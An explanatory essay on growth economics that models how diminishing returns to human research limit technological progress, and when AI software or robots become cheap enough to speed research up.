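# Diminishing returns to human research and the arrival of the first useful research robot

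## The claim and the growth model behind it

Economists trace most of the long rise in living standards to better technology, which here includes designs, methods, software and scientific results. Technology comes from research, and people have always done most of it. The claim is that technology advances slowly as long as people do all the research, because each advance takes more effort than the last and the number of people who can supply that effort grows slowly. Under the same claim, progress can speed up once machines can do research, because a richer economy builds more machines but does not raise more people.

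Most of the argument depends on the observation that capital accumulates with output and labour does not. Trammell and Korinek (2023) start from this observation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models in which machines take over human work. If anything, wealth seems to go with smaller families. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives a fertility rate of 1.7 births per woman for the high-income countries as a group, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. Better training can only partly make up for the shortage of researchers. Schooling makes a researcher more productive, but nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school, so education raises the quality of researchers to a higher level and then stops adding to growth.

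A useful robot is any machine, including software, that does a research task at lower cost than a person would. The phrase is not an established term in economics. A pipetting arm in a biology laboratory can qualify, and so can a program that designs and runs experiments on rented computer chips. Software matters most for the potential scale of the effect. Suppose AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^15 computations per second. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity had been doubling about every ten months. This is a large assumption, so the figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude. One common measure of what software can actually do is the time horizon,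 which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### The idea production function

Growth theory puts the link between research and progress into one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, an index of how productive existing ideas make everyone's work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is the research effort at a given moment, counted in researchers or their equivalent. δ (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. It depends partly on the choice of units, and Jones leaves it out. The two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta), represent two kinds of diminishing returns that are easy to confuse.

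λ is the duplication penalty: how much progress responds to more research effort at one time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, has a simple example. Double everything that goes into a car factory and you can at least make twice as many cars. Double everything that goes into research, and the second team may write the same paper as the first, which is worth almost nothing because one copy of an idea already serves everyone. With λ = 1 there is no such waste. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

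β is idea difficulty: how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances. Computer chips are the standard case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady rate, but Jones reports that by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. Those engineers were not all repeating one another's work. They were working on a harder problem than their predecessors had.

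Spreading the same work over more years reduces the loss from λ but not the loss from β. With λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers working for one year do as much effective research as one researcher working for ten years, so a society could avoid most of the duplication by going slowly. It would still face β, because the hard ideas are still there when the researchers reach them.

The exponent on A in the equation is 1−β, and β determines what "harder" means. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed research team produces bigger absolute improvements as technology advances, because old ideas help with new ones, but the improvements shrink as a percentage of what already exists. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year. If β is above 1, the absolute improvements also get smaller. Some economists write φ for 1−β.

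The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1/3, cumulative effort has to double three times, an eightfold increase, for technology to double once.

### Growth when only people do research

Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns the speed of progress into a growth rate, g:

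g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Now let the number of researchers grow at a rate n per year. The term R^λ then grows at λn, which pushes g up. The term A^(−β) shrinks at β times g, which pulls g down. Growth holds steady only when the two cancel, so that λn = βg, and therefore

g = λn/β

or r times n. The balance also corrects itself. If technology runs ahead of this path, ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply, and growth slows until the two are back in step.

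Jones reads the aggregate US data as roughly consistent with β = 3 if λ = 1. On those values, researcher numbers growing at 3% a year sustain technological growth of 1% a year, and if researcher numbers grow at 1%, technology manages a third of a percent. That second case may not be far off. US research employment grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from then to 2018, and the OECD countries together show a similar slowdown. (Adding China and Russia removes most of it, though how much of China's research pushes the frontier forward and how much is catching up is hard to tell.)

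Neither δ nor the share of the population in research appears in the formula. A country that moves more of its people into research gets better technology than it would otherwise have had, and faster growth on the way there. But the share cannot rise past 100%, and once it stops rising, the growth rate gradually returns to λn/β.

With a fixed number of researchers, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. The path towards zero comes from solving the equation with R held constant:

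g(t) = g(0) / (1 + β g(0) t)

If growth starts at 2% a year and β = 1, it falls to 1% after 50 years and to 0.5% after 150, with each halving taking twice as long as the last. At β = 3, the first halving takes about 17 years. Technology keeps improving in this case, but by an ever smaller percentage. Jones shows that if the research workforce shrinks, technology instead approaches a ceiling. With λ and β both equal to 1, growth starting at 2% a year and the number of researchers falling by 1% a year, the ceiling is three times the starting level of technology.

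### From Romer to Jones

The original form of the equation was more optimistic. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a model in which profit-seeking firms pay for research and every other researcher can learn from the resulting designs without paying. In his model, dA/dt = δ H A, where H is the human capital used in research, which includes education and experience as well as the number of researchers. In the notation above, λ = 1 and β = 0. The growth rate is then δH, so a constant research workforce produces constant growth for ever, and doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate.

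Romer wrote that unbounded growth in his model is "more like an assumption than a result". He chose the model's form partly because it made the algebra tractable and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also noted that if knowledge helped researchers less than proportionally, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He regarded which case described the world as an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

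*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) rejected β = 0 on empirical grounds. With β = 0, a larger research effort should mean faster growth, but the industrialised economies had not sped up as their research effort expanded. Jones kept most of Romer's model and let ideas get harder to find. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A larger population still produces more ideas and a higher level of income, but not a permanently higher growth rate.

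The question isn't entirely settled. A later family of models keeps β = 0 within each product line and assumes that new product lines absorb the extra researchers, so the number working on any one product stays about constant. Jones thinks the evidence from individual technologies, such as chips, counts against this. The claim about machines is usually made with the semi-endogenous model, and the choice of model matters a good deal. If β is well above 0, machines have to overcome diminishing returns to make growth accelerate, but if β = 0 it takes very little, and the puzzle is why growth hasn't accelerated already.

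### What machines change, and four patterns of growth

Machines enter the equation through R. Suppose they do all the research, and people still do all the other work. Output then rises with both technology and the size of the workforce, L. If the economy puts a steady share of its output into building research machines, R rises in proportion to A times L. Trammell and Korinek substitute this into the growth equation and get

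g ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Before, better technology entered only as a drag, through A^(−β). Now it also supplies researchers, and the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger, which is to say on whether r is above or below 1. (If machines take over only some of the tasks, the feedback is weaker.) People often describe any favourable outcome here as growth "taking off", but the model allows at least four quite different ones.

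The mildest outcome is a one-off jump in the level of technology, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Jones calculates that tripling the world's researchers, by giving talented people in China, India and elsewhere the chance to do research, would eventually raise incomes by a factor of about 1.44. A machine that tripled what each researcher gets done, and never improved after that, would have the same effect. A jump in level can take a very long time to finish, and in the meantime it looks like faster growth. If growth starts at 2% and the long-run rate is 1%, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to the long-run rate when β = 3, and 203 years when β = 0.2. On Jones's rough accounting, more than 80% of US growth in income per person since the 1950s came from temporary changes of this kind, chiefly more schooling and a rising share of people in research. He puts the long-run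 rate at around 0.3% a year, compared with the 2% Americans are used to. His estimate depends on an assumed value for the overall returns to ideas, so I wouldn't treat it as precise, but even with a fair amount of error the long-run rate would still be well below 2%.

The next pattern is a higher steady growth rate, which the equation gives when r is below 1. Balancing the terms as before yields g = λn/(β−λ), where n is now the growth rate of the workforce. This is 1/(1−r) times the human-only rate. At r = 1/3, the value Trammell and Korinek take from the historical literature, growth rises from a third of n to half of n, a real gain but not a transformative one. At r = 0.9 it would rise tenfold, so modest disagreements about r lead to very different predictions about the effect of research machines.

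Acceleration means a growth rate that keeps rising. It happens here if r is exactly 1 and the workforce grows, because A then drops out of the growth equation and g rises with L^λ. If λ = 1 and the workforce grows at 1% a year, the growth rate doubles about every 70 years. Romer's original equation behaves the same way if the number of human researchers keeps increasing, which is the prediction that failed. In this pattern, technology grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

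Explosive growth is acceleration so strong that the model reaches infinite technology or output in finite time. It requires r above 1, and then even a constant workforce is enough. The earlier and longer edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), works through the case in which dA/dt equals A squared, which is also what Romer's equation becomes when machines replace the researchers. If the first doubling of technology takes one period, the second takes half a period and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two periods. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into roughly three and a half periods. The literature sometimes calls growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date a Type I growth explosion, and growth that reaches infinity in finite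 time a Type II explosion.

Trammell and Korinek treat the explosive case, in which output becomes infinite, as a path that an economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or some other input that has not recently been scarce begins to limit growth.

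## When a research machine first pays for itself

The balance between λ and β matters only once machines are doing research, and a laboratory has no reason to use a machine for a task that a person does more cheaply. The date at which machines enter research therefore depends on their cost as well as their abilities. For some research tasks, machines became cheaper than people long ago. Electronic computers, for example, replaced rooms full of people doing arithmetic by hand. For other tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, a machine may still cost many times as much as a person, or be unable to do the task at all.

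### The cost threshold

Suppose a machine costs c per hour to run, counting the interest on its purchase price, its loss of value, its electricity and its repairs. Let x be its productivity relative to a person's, so that a machine with x = 0.5 gets through half as much of the task in an hour. The machine then needs c/x dollars to do what a person does in an hour, and it is worth using when

c/x ≤ w

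where w is the hourly wage for the task. A machine that costs $20 an hour and works at half human speed becomes worth using when the wage reaches $40. It also becomes worth using at a wage of $20 if its speed doubles, or if its running cost halves. The same machine can be past the threshold for one task and far from it for another, or past it in one country only.

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), the economist Joseph Zeira built this comparison into growth theory. He studied inventions that reduce the labour needed for a task but require more capital. He found that only countries with high productivity adopt them, and that adoption then widens the productivity gap between countries. For example, a machine that costs $200,000 a year and does the work of four technicians breaks even where technicians earn $50,000. Where they earn $20,000, the four technicians cost only $80,000,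 so employers don't buy the machine even though they know it exists and works.

The 1998 model took the arrival of new inventions as given. In Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006), people invent machines when there is demand for them, and the adoption rule appears in full. The old way of doing a task needs l units of labour and k units of capital, mostly tools and buildings. The machine needs m units of capital and no labour. With a wage w and a gross return on capital R, producers switch when

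(m − k)/l ≤ w/R

The left-hand side is the extra capital needed to save one unit of labour, and the right-hand side is the price of labour relative to that of capital. Tasks differ in m, which rises without limit for the hardest jobs (Zeira's examples are the chief executive and the engineer). Machines therefore spread from easy tasks to hard ones.

Zeira adds a feedback through wages to the simple threshold. When machines take over some tasks, those tasks get done in greater quantity. Because the tasks complement one another, the people doing the remaining tasks become more valuable, so their wages rise and the next machine becomes worth buying. But if the economy's overall productivity is too low, wages stop rising before that point, and growth slows to a stop or never starts. In the main version of the model, a new machine costs nothing to invent, so the difficulty of finding ideas doesn't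 affect when it arrives.

In Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the price of computers falls steadily, and nobody builds a machine to replace a person until the wage covers its cost. That cost includes both the interest the owner gives up on the purchase price and the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. With interest at 5% and prices halving every two years, a $10,000 computer costs about $4,000 a year to own, compared with $500 if its price held steady. Rapid price falls therefore give buyers a reason to wait, although they also bring forward the point when a machine pays for itself.

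Hanson then lines up all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. At any moment there is a border job, where the human advantage just offsets the higher human wage. Computers do everything below it and people do everything above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. The model has no special date at which someone invents machine intelligence, but the border can move quickly. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large for the job three quarters of the way up the line as for the job one quarter of the way up. Hanson calculates that computers could take over the middle half of all jobs in four years, if their prices halved every two years and output per person grew by an average of 22% a year.

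The paper's model gives growth of 4.3% a year while computers do few jobs and 45% a year when they do most of them. These figures assume that computer prices keep halving every two years without any extra effort and that people can build new machines instantly. Hanson assumed the price trend and did not derive it from research, so his main model contains nothing like β. He also cited a projection from historical trends, with large uncertainties, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

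### Development costs and partial automation

The condition c/x ≤ w leaves out the cost of getting a machine ready for a task. If a laboratory spends $1 million adapting a system that saves $20 per use, the system needs 50,000 uses to break even. A standard blood test can be run that many times, but a good deal of research consists of experiments nobody has tried before, which don't provide enough uses to recover the cost.

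*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to pay for. Accuracy improves predictably with more data, computing and model size, but with diminishing returns, so the last few percentage points can cost orders of magnitude more than the first. A firm often does best to buy a less accurate system that handles part of the task and pay people to do the rest.

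The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, with required accuracy levels from a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. For individual firms, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks, and most of that automation was partial. The share rose sharply when a single provider could spread the development cost over every firm with the same task. The 11% covers only computer vision, and the researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to break the tasks into parts. The exact number may therefore not apply to research, but the effect of scale should, because a general model that thousands of laboratories rent can be worth using for tasks that would never justify building a dedicated system.

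Partial automation also makes the date harder to define. A machine that drafts an analysis for a person to check can pass the threshold for drafting alone, years before it passes the threshold for the whole job, and c must include the cost of the checking.

### How long the wait is

Call the starting cost gap G. It is the machine's cost for an hour's worth of human work, c/x, divided by the wage w. If G is 100, the machine is a hundred times too expensive. The gap shrinks as the machine's productivity grows (at rate g_x) and as the wage grows (at rate g_w). It widens if the running cost of machines grows (at rate g_c), and narrows if that cost falls. With steady rates, the gap reaches 1 after

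T = ln G / (g_x + g_w − g_c)

years. Because x measures the machine against a person, g_x is the machine's rate of improvement minus the person's own. If the denominator is zero or negative, a machine that starts out too expensive never becomes worth using.

This is arithmetic on the standard model and not a forecast. To connect it to the idea production function, suppose that machines improve in step with the general level of technology A. With people doing all the research, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β. If wages and machine costs are constant, the wait becomes

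T = β ln G / (λn)

so it is proportional to idea difficulty. Take G = 100, λ = 1 and researcher numbers growing at n = 4% a year. The table gives the wait for three values of β. The outer two are close to historical estimates for the US economy as a whole (3.1) and for computer chips (0.2).

| Idea difficulty β | Starting growth of technology | Wait, researchers growing 4% a year | Same, with wages growing 1.5% a year | Wait if researcher numbers stay fixed |
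|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.3% a year | 357 years | 165 years | about 40 million years |
| 1 | 4% a year | 115 years | 84 years | 2,475 years |
| 0.2 | 20% a year | 23 years | 21 years | 38 years |

The wait is proportional to the logarithm of the cost gap, so a machine that is ten times too expensive takes half as long to pay for itself as one that is a hundred times too expensive. The wait also depends strongly on how fast the research workforce grows. If it grows at 2% a year, every wait in the third column doubles.

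Wage growth shortens the wait most where technology improves slowly. At β = 3.1, wages rising at 1.5% a year close more of the gap than the machine's own improvement does, and the wait falls from 357 years to about 165. Only wage growth for the same task done at the same speed counts, because a technician who earns more for working twice as fast is no easier for a machine to undercut.

The last column is based on a fixed research workforce, for which growth decays towards zero. With β = 1 and growth starting at 4%, technology after t years is 1 + 0.04t times its starting level, so a hundredfold improvement takes 2,475 years. At β = 3.1 it takes tens of millions of years, which is effectively never. These figures hold wages constant, which is a pessimistic assumption. If wages rise in proportion to technology, technology only has to improve tenfold, because the tenfold rise in wages supplies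 the rest. At β = 1 the wait is then 225 years, so the result depends heavily on what happens to wages.

A one-time increase in the number of researchers, with no change in how fast that number grows, does little to shorten a long wait. Doubling the number of researchers today gives the economy as many as it would otherwise have had ln 2/n years later. At n = 4% that is about 17 years, and a distant threshold arrives about that much sooner. The wait falls from 357 years to 340 at β = 3.1, and from 115 to 98 at β = 1. At β = 0.2 the threshold is too close for the extra researchers to have their full effect, and the wait falls by about nine years, to 14. The 17 years does not depend on λ, because the duplication penalty applies equally to researchers who arrive now and to those who would have arrived later.

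Machine prices make the largest difference. If running costs fell as fast as Hanson assumed for computers, halving every two years, a hundredfold gap would close in about 13 years even at β = 3.1. Two people who accept the same growth model can therefore disagree by centuries if one thinks of research machines as software on ever cheaper chips and the other thinks of them as ordinary equipment. But chips are only part of a research machine's cost, and once computing is cheap, the other parts determine how fast the total falls.

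### Why the switch itself brings no gain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that under ordinary conditions progress does not jump when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. In their model, the productivity of machines and of people differs by task and changes over time, and firms hand a task to a machine when the two cost the same for the same work. The switch therefore saves nothing at that moment and adds nothing to productivity.

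The benefit comes later, because the machine now doing the task improves faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti write growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) as the sum of two parts. One is a baseline that includes people's own improvement. The other is capital's share of income multiplied by the difference between the rates at which machines and people improve. In the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year, capital earned about 35% of income, and the baseline was about −0.1% a year. Machines must therefore have improved roughly 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people. Across all the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied, the difference was at least 3 points.

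A laboratory might spend a tenth of its budget on one task and hand that task to a machine that costs as much as the people it replaces. If the machine's cost then falls by 3% a year relative to a person's, the laboratory saves about 0.3% of its budget after one year. After 23 years, the task costs half as much as it would have with people, and the saving is about 5%. Because the savings grow so gradually, the laboratory's results would not show the year it switched.

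Over a long period, the effect is very large. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They had no direct record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. The result about the switch itself doesn't depend on these data or this assumption, since it follows from the two costs being equal.

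The gain from switching to a machine starts small only if the switch is smooth. AI developers release models in versions, and a new version may do a task at a tenth of the human cost when the previous one could not do it at all. A laboratory that adopts it immediately saves 90% on that task. An organisation that switches years after the machine became cheaper also sees a large gain, because it gets several years of improvement at once. A large measured gain on adoption may therefore come from either an abrupt improvement in the machine or a late switch.

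AI may also improve much faster after the switch than past machines have. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that even if the first AI able to do all human cognitive work only matched human workers on cost, its cost would fall to a fraction of theirs within a year. If he is right, the quiet period after the threshold would last months, rather than the decades it would last at the historical 3 points a year.

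### Physical research work

So far x has been a single number for a single task, but most research projects mix thinking with physical work, such as pipetting, soldering, feeding animals and cleaning lenses. Software can take over the thinking without doing the physical work. A machine that does the physical work also needs motors, grippers and sensors, which have a separate cost threshold that they will probably reach later.

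Binder calculates that a robot costing $30,000 could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of one worker at $30 an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of labour at that wage, or about six weeks of continuous work. The price isn't absurd either. The Chinese maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But Binder's scenario assumes that AI can already do people's cognitive work, including controlling a robot well. The performance of today's robots doesn't disprove a claim about that future machine, but it shows how much would have to change.

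Utilisation is the most obvious problem. Working one 40-hour shift a week, the same robot takes 25 weeks to pay for itself. The humanoid Figure 02 ran for a little over 1,250 hours in 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it only loaded metal parts, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoids in car factories. At that rate, the 1,000 hours in Binder's calculation would take almost nine months, even for a robot as fast as a person. A research laboratory might use its robot even less, because it may have only ten hours of pipetting a week and the robot would have to wait while cells grow.

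The next term, x, is the robot's speed relative to a skilled worker's. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids that load parts in a Chinese bearing factory. Each robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, so x is about 0.4. At Binder's wage, an hour of such a robot's time replaces $12 of labour, and the payback time on one shift grows to about 62 weeks.

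Failures and upkeep lengthen the payback time. The Kuavo robots succeed more than 98% of the time after some 15,000 practice grasps. At a 2% failure rate, a robot handling 96 parts an hour fails about twice an hour. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, that costs $4.80 an hour, or 40% of the saving. With another $3,000 a year for upkeep, the robot pays for itself in about two and a half years on one shift. Running it day and night would cut that to six months, provided that upkeep costs did not rise, there was enough work, and someone was there at night to deal with failures. The five minutes and the $3,000 are assumptions, but neither is extreme.

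Purchase price can matter more than any of these. Centrum.cz cites a study by the consultancy Nexery that puts a complete humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. At $100,000, with upkeep scaled to match, the slow robot on a single shift would take about 20 years to pay for itself, probably longer than it would last. Nexery expects prices to fall to about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade and the payback period in labour-intensive plants to drop below a year. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told reporters that humanoids sometimes solve a problem worth a few tens of euros at a cost of several hundred thousand (Clubic, *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles ne seraient finalement pas si utiles que ça*).

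Some robots do better. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a machine that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker took about 18. That gives x of about 1.4, so at a wage of $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 18 weeks on one shift, before upkeep. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing, estimates a payback time of about 18 months and reports a 97% success rate with one product and one type of fabric. These figures come from the makers, and Centrum.cz notes that no company has publicly documented payback on a car assembly line. AGIBOT, another Chinese maker, has proposed measuring robots' useful output as the number of active robots times their autonomous hours times their work rate relative to a benchmark. This measure leaves out what the robots cost,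 so it doesn't show payback, as PYMNTS points out in its headline, *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*.

The good results come from fixed stations where a robot repeats the same movement all day. Laboratories have long used dedicated equipment for work like this. A general-purpose robot would have to do the more varied work that remains, where reliability is much lower. Figure, the company behind Figure 02, reports that its newer robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without the data on human behaviour completed 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The improvement is large, but a laboratory can't use a robot that ruins nearly half the samples. Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. A protocol with 50 steps, each of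 which succeeds 98% of the time, finishes without a mistake on only 36% of attempts. To reach 95%, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

### Why AI may direct human hands first

If software passes its threshold while robots are still too expensive, the cheapest arrangement is for AI to plan the work and people to carry it out. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, expects this to be the first stage of automation in physical production. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would follow their work, advise them and coordinate many of them at once. The note's guess is that better-directed workers, better-run firms and more people moving into manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold without better robots, but that number comes from multiplying three loose estimates and deserves little weight.

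The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence for the number. There are huge written records of how people do office work but very few records of how they use their hands, and collecting data in the physical world is expensive. AI software and robots also improve at different speeds. Forethought puts the doubling time at about two years for computing per dollar and a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms, against perhaps one to four years for robots. If the gains in computing and algorithms multiply, a tenfold cost gap closes in a little over two years for software. For robots, it closes in 3 to 13 years.

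Binder would object that robot hardware is already good enough and only the control is missing. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have long used remote manipulators for skilled work with radioactive material. On that view, an AI that can plan an experiment could soon also drive a cheap gripper, and the stage in which AI directs human hands would be short. He may well be right about much of the remaining gap, since the slow cycles and dropped parts in today's factories are at least partly control problems. But better control would not make motors cheaper or give a robot enough work to keep it busy overnight. Forethought also notes that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, while millions of humanoids would take years to produce.

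How long people keep the manual work then depends partly on their wages. Zeira's feedback suggests they would lose it sooner, because cheap planning makes manual work more valuable, which raises wages and brings robots to the threshold earlier. But if many of the people AI displaces from planning and analysis take manual jobs, wages there could fall. If a technician will follow an AI's instructions for $15 an hour instead of $30, a robot has to do the same work at half the cost to compete.

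## Growth after machines take over some research tasks

When machines take over only some research tasks, progress may or may not speed up, depending on whether machine work can replace human work in the remaining tasks. An example is a laboratory where AI plans the experiments and technicians carry them out. If machine work can make up for human work anywhere in a project, the first useful machine is enough to start the feedback in which better technology increases research effort, although the effect is tiny at first. If a project needs all of its tasks and only people can do some of them, those tasks can limit the whole project to human speed. Machines may then have to take over nearly all the tasks before growth accelerates.

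### Machines that can do everything a researcher does

In the case most favourable to machines, machine effort M simply adds to human effort L:

R = L + M

Suppose machine effort M starts at 1% of human effort L and doubles every year, while the number of people stays fixed. Machine effort matches human effort after log₂ 100 years, or about 6.6. Hardly anyone would notice for the first half of that time, since after three years machines add only 8% to human effort. After ten years, machines do about ten times as much research as people.

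The delay depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% pushes the crossover back only from 6.6 years to ten. If machine effort doubles every ten months, as the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips recently has, a 1% start reaches the crossover in 5.5 years. Progress speeds up by less than effort does because of the duplication penalty. With λ = 0.5, research after ten years is a little over three times as fast as it would be with people alone at the same level of technology.

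An economy also has to start building such machines. In a model from Trammell and Korinek, capital can be equipment that people use or robots that do what people do. While equipment is scarce, an extra dollar of equipment adds more to output than an extra dollar of robots. If capital earns a third of income, robots become worth building once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that does one worker's job. For a $1 million robot, that threshold is $500,000 of equipment per worker. Wages rise as equipment accumulates, so the economy eventually reaches the threshold even if robots never improve.

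Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if only total effort matters, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a weak AI model would equal a strong one. This is hard to believe, so the usual remedy is to split research into tasks, some of which a given machine cannot do at all.

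### When some tasks still need people

In a project with two tasks, running experiments and analysing the data, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far a laboratory shifts towards analysis when analysis gets cheaper. For each 1% fall in the cost of analysis relative to experiments, the amount of analysis per experiment rises by about σ%. If σ is 0.5 and analysis becomes a hundred times cheaper, the laboratory does ten times as much analysis per experiment and, for every dollar it spends on experiments, spends a tenth as much on analysis as before. If σ is 2, it does 10,000 times as much analysis per experiment with the same fall in cost, because analysis can largely replace experiments.

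The next table gives total research output when analysis grows and the number of experiments stays the same. Both tasks have equal weight, and output starts at 1.

| σ | Ten times the analysis | A hundred times | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| Infinite (effort simply adds up) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

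When σ is below 1, experiments always limit output, but the limit can be very high if σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.9, unlimited analysis would multiply output by 512.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put this structure into the idea production function. They treat research as a very large number of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share that may grow over time. The effect of a one-time increase in that share depends on σ.

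When σ is below 1, a single rise in the automated share raises the level of technology once but does not change the long-run growth rate. Machines accumulate as the economy grows, but the people doing the remaining tasks become the constraint. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect across industries in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, so overall growth came to depend more on slowly improving services.

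With σ exactly 1, a single rise in the automated share raises the growth rate permanently. It can even produce explosive growth while people still do some of the work. The condition, in Trammell and Korinek's version, is that the automated share of research divided by the human share of production exceeds β. If machines do half the tasks in each, β below 1 is enough. (The published proof contained a mistake. A copy that Charles Jones has annotated credits Trammell with a correct one, and the result stands.)

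With σ above 1, accumulating more machines is enough for explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even if machines take over no further tasks, because researchers are no longer a necessary input. Aghion and colleagues regard σ below 1 as the natural case partly for this reason. The historical record supports their view, since economies have accumulated machines for two centuries without growth exploding.

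Tadepalli notes that no direct estimate of σ exists for AI and human researchers. Growth models commonly use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on studies of machines and workers across the whole economy. The value may also change as laboratories reorganise their work. For example, protein shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold can replace some measurements that used to take months in a laboratory. If enough experiments have such substitutes, an AI's inability to run experiments may hold research back much less than its list of missing skills suggests.

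### Automation at a steady pace

The discussion so far has assumed that the automated share rises only once. Aghion and colleagues also consider machines that take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains the result with a simplified example in which technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. Everyone in the world is an inventor, and the population grows by 0.7% a year. It therefore doubles every century, and technology advances one step every 100 years.

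If robots do all the inventing, growth is explosive. Clancy assumes that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots but only doubles the work needed for the next step, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last.

Even when robots do most of the inventing, progress still depends on how many hours people can spend on the remaining tasks. Suppose robots take over 2.3% of those tasks each year, so that after a century people do only about 10% of the tasks they started with. Each step still requires twice as many human hours as the last on every remaining task. The human hours available per task grow by 0.7% a year from population growth and by 2.3% a year as people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. At the combined rate of 3% a year, the hours double in about 23 years.

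Civilisation now climbs one step every 23 years instead of every 100, but the pace then stays constant. A step takes just as long when machines do 90% of the tasks as when they do 1%, because nobody can start the next step until people have finished their part of the current one.

Long-run growth depends on the pace of automation and hardly at all on how many tasks machines have already taken over. If machines reached 90% of the tasks and then stopped, progress would eventually fall back to one step a century. If they kept taking over tasks at a steady pace, a step would take 30 years with a constant population and about 53 years with a population shrinking by 1% a year. Steady automation can therefore replace population growth as the source of long-run progress.

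In the notation of the idea production function, with a for the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, long-run growth is

g = λ(n + a/(1−σ))/β

Clancy's example corresponds to σ = 0, where no task can make up for another. At σ = 0.5, each percentage point of automation has twice the effect, because a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human work with more machine work. The hours then effectively grow by 5.3% a year, and a step takes 13 years.

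The same arithmetic gives the size of the one-off jump from partial automation. If machines do a share α of the tasks and machine labour is unlimited, research capacity can reach at most

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

At 90% automation, research effort is 10 times the human-only level for σ = 0 and 100 times for σ = 0.5. A hundredfold increase in research effort is therefore compatible with "no acceleration."

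Clancy thinks growth in the computer age fits the steady case. Word processors, statistics packages and search engines took over one research task after another, while growth stayed steady or slowed. This is weak evidence for the steady case, because growth would have followed the same path if those tools had saved researchers only a small share of their time.

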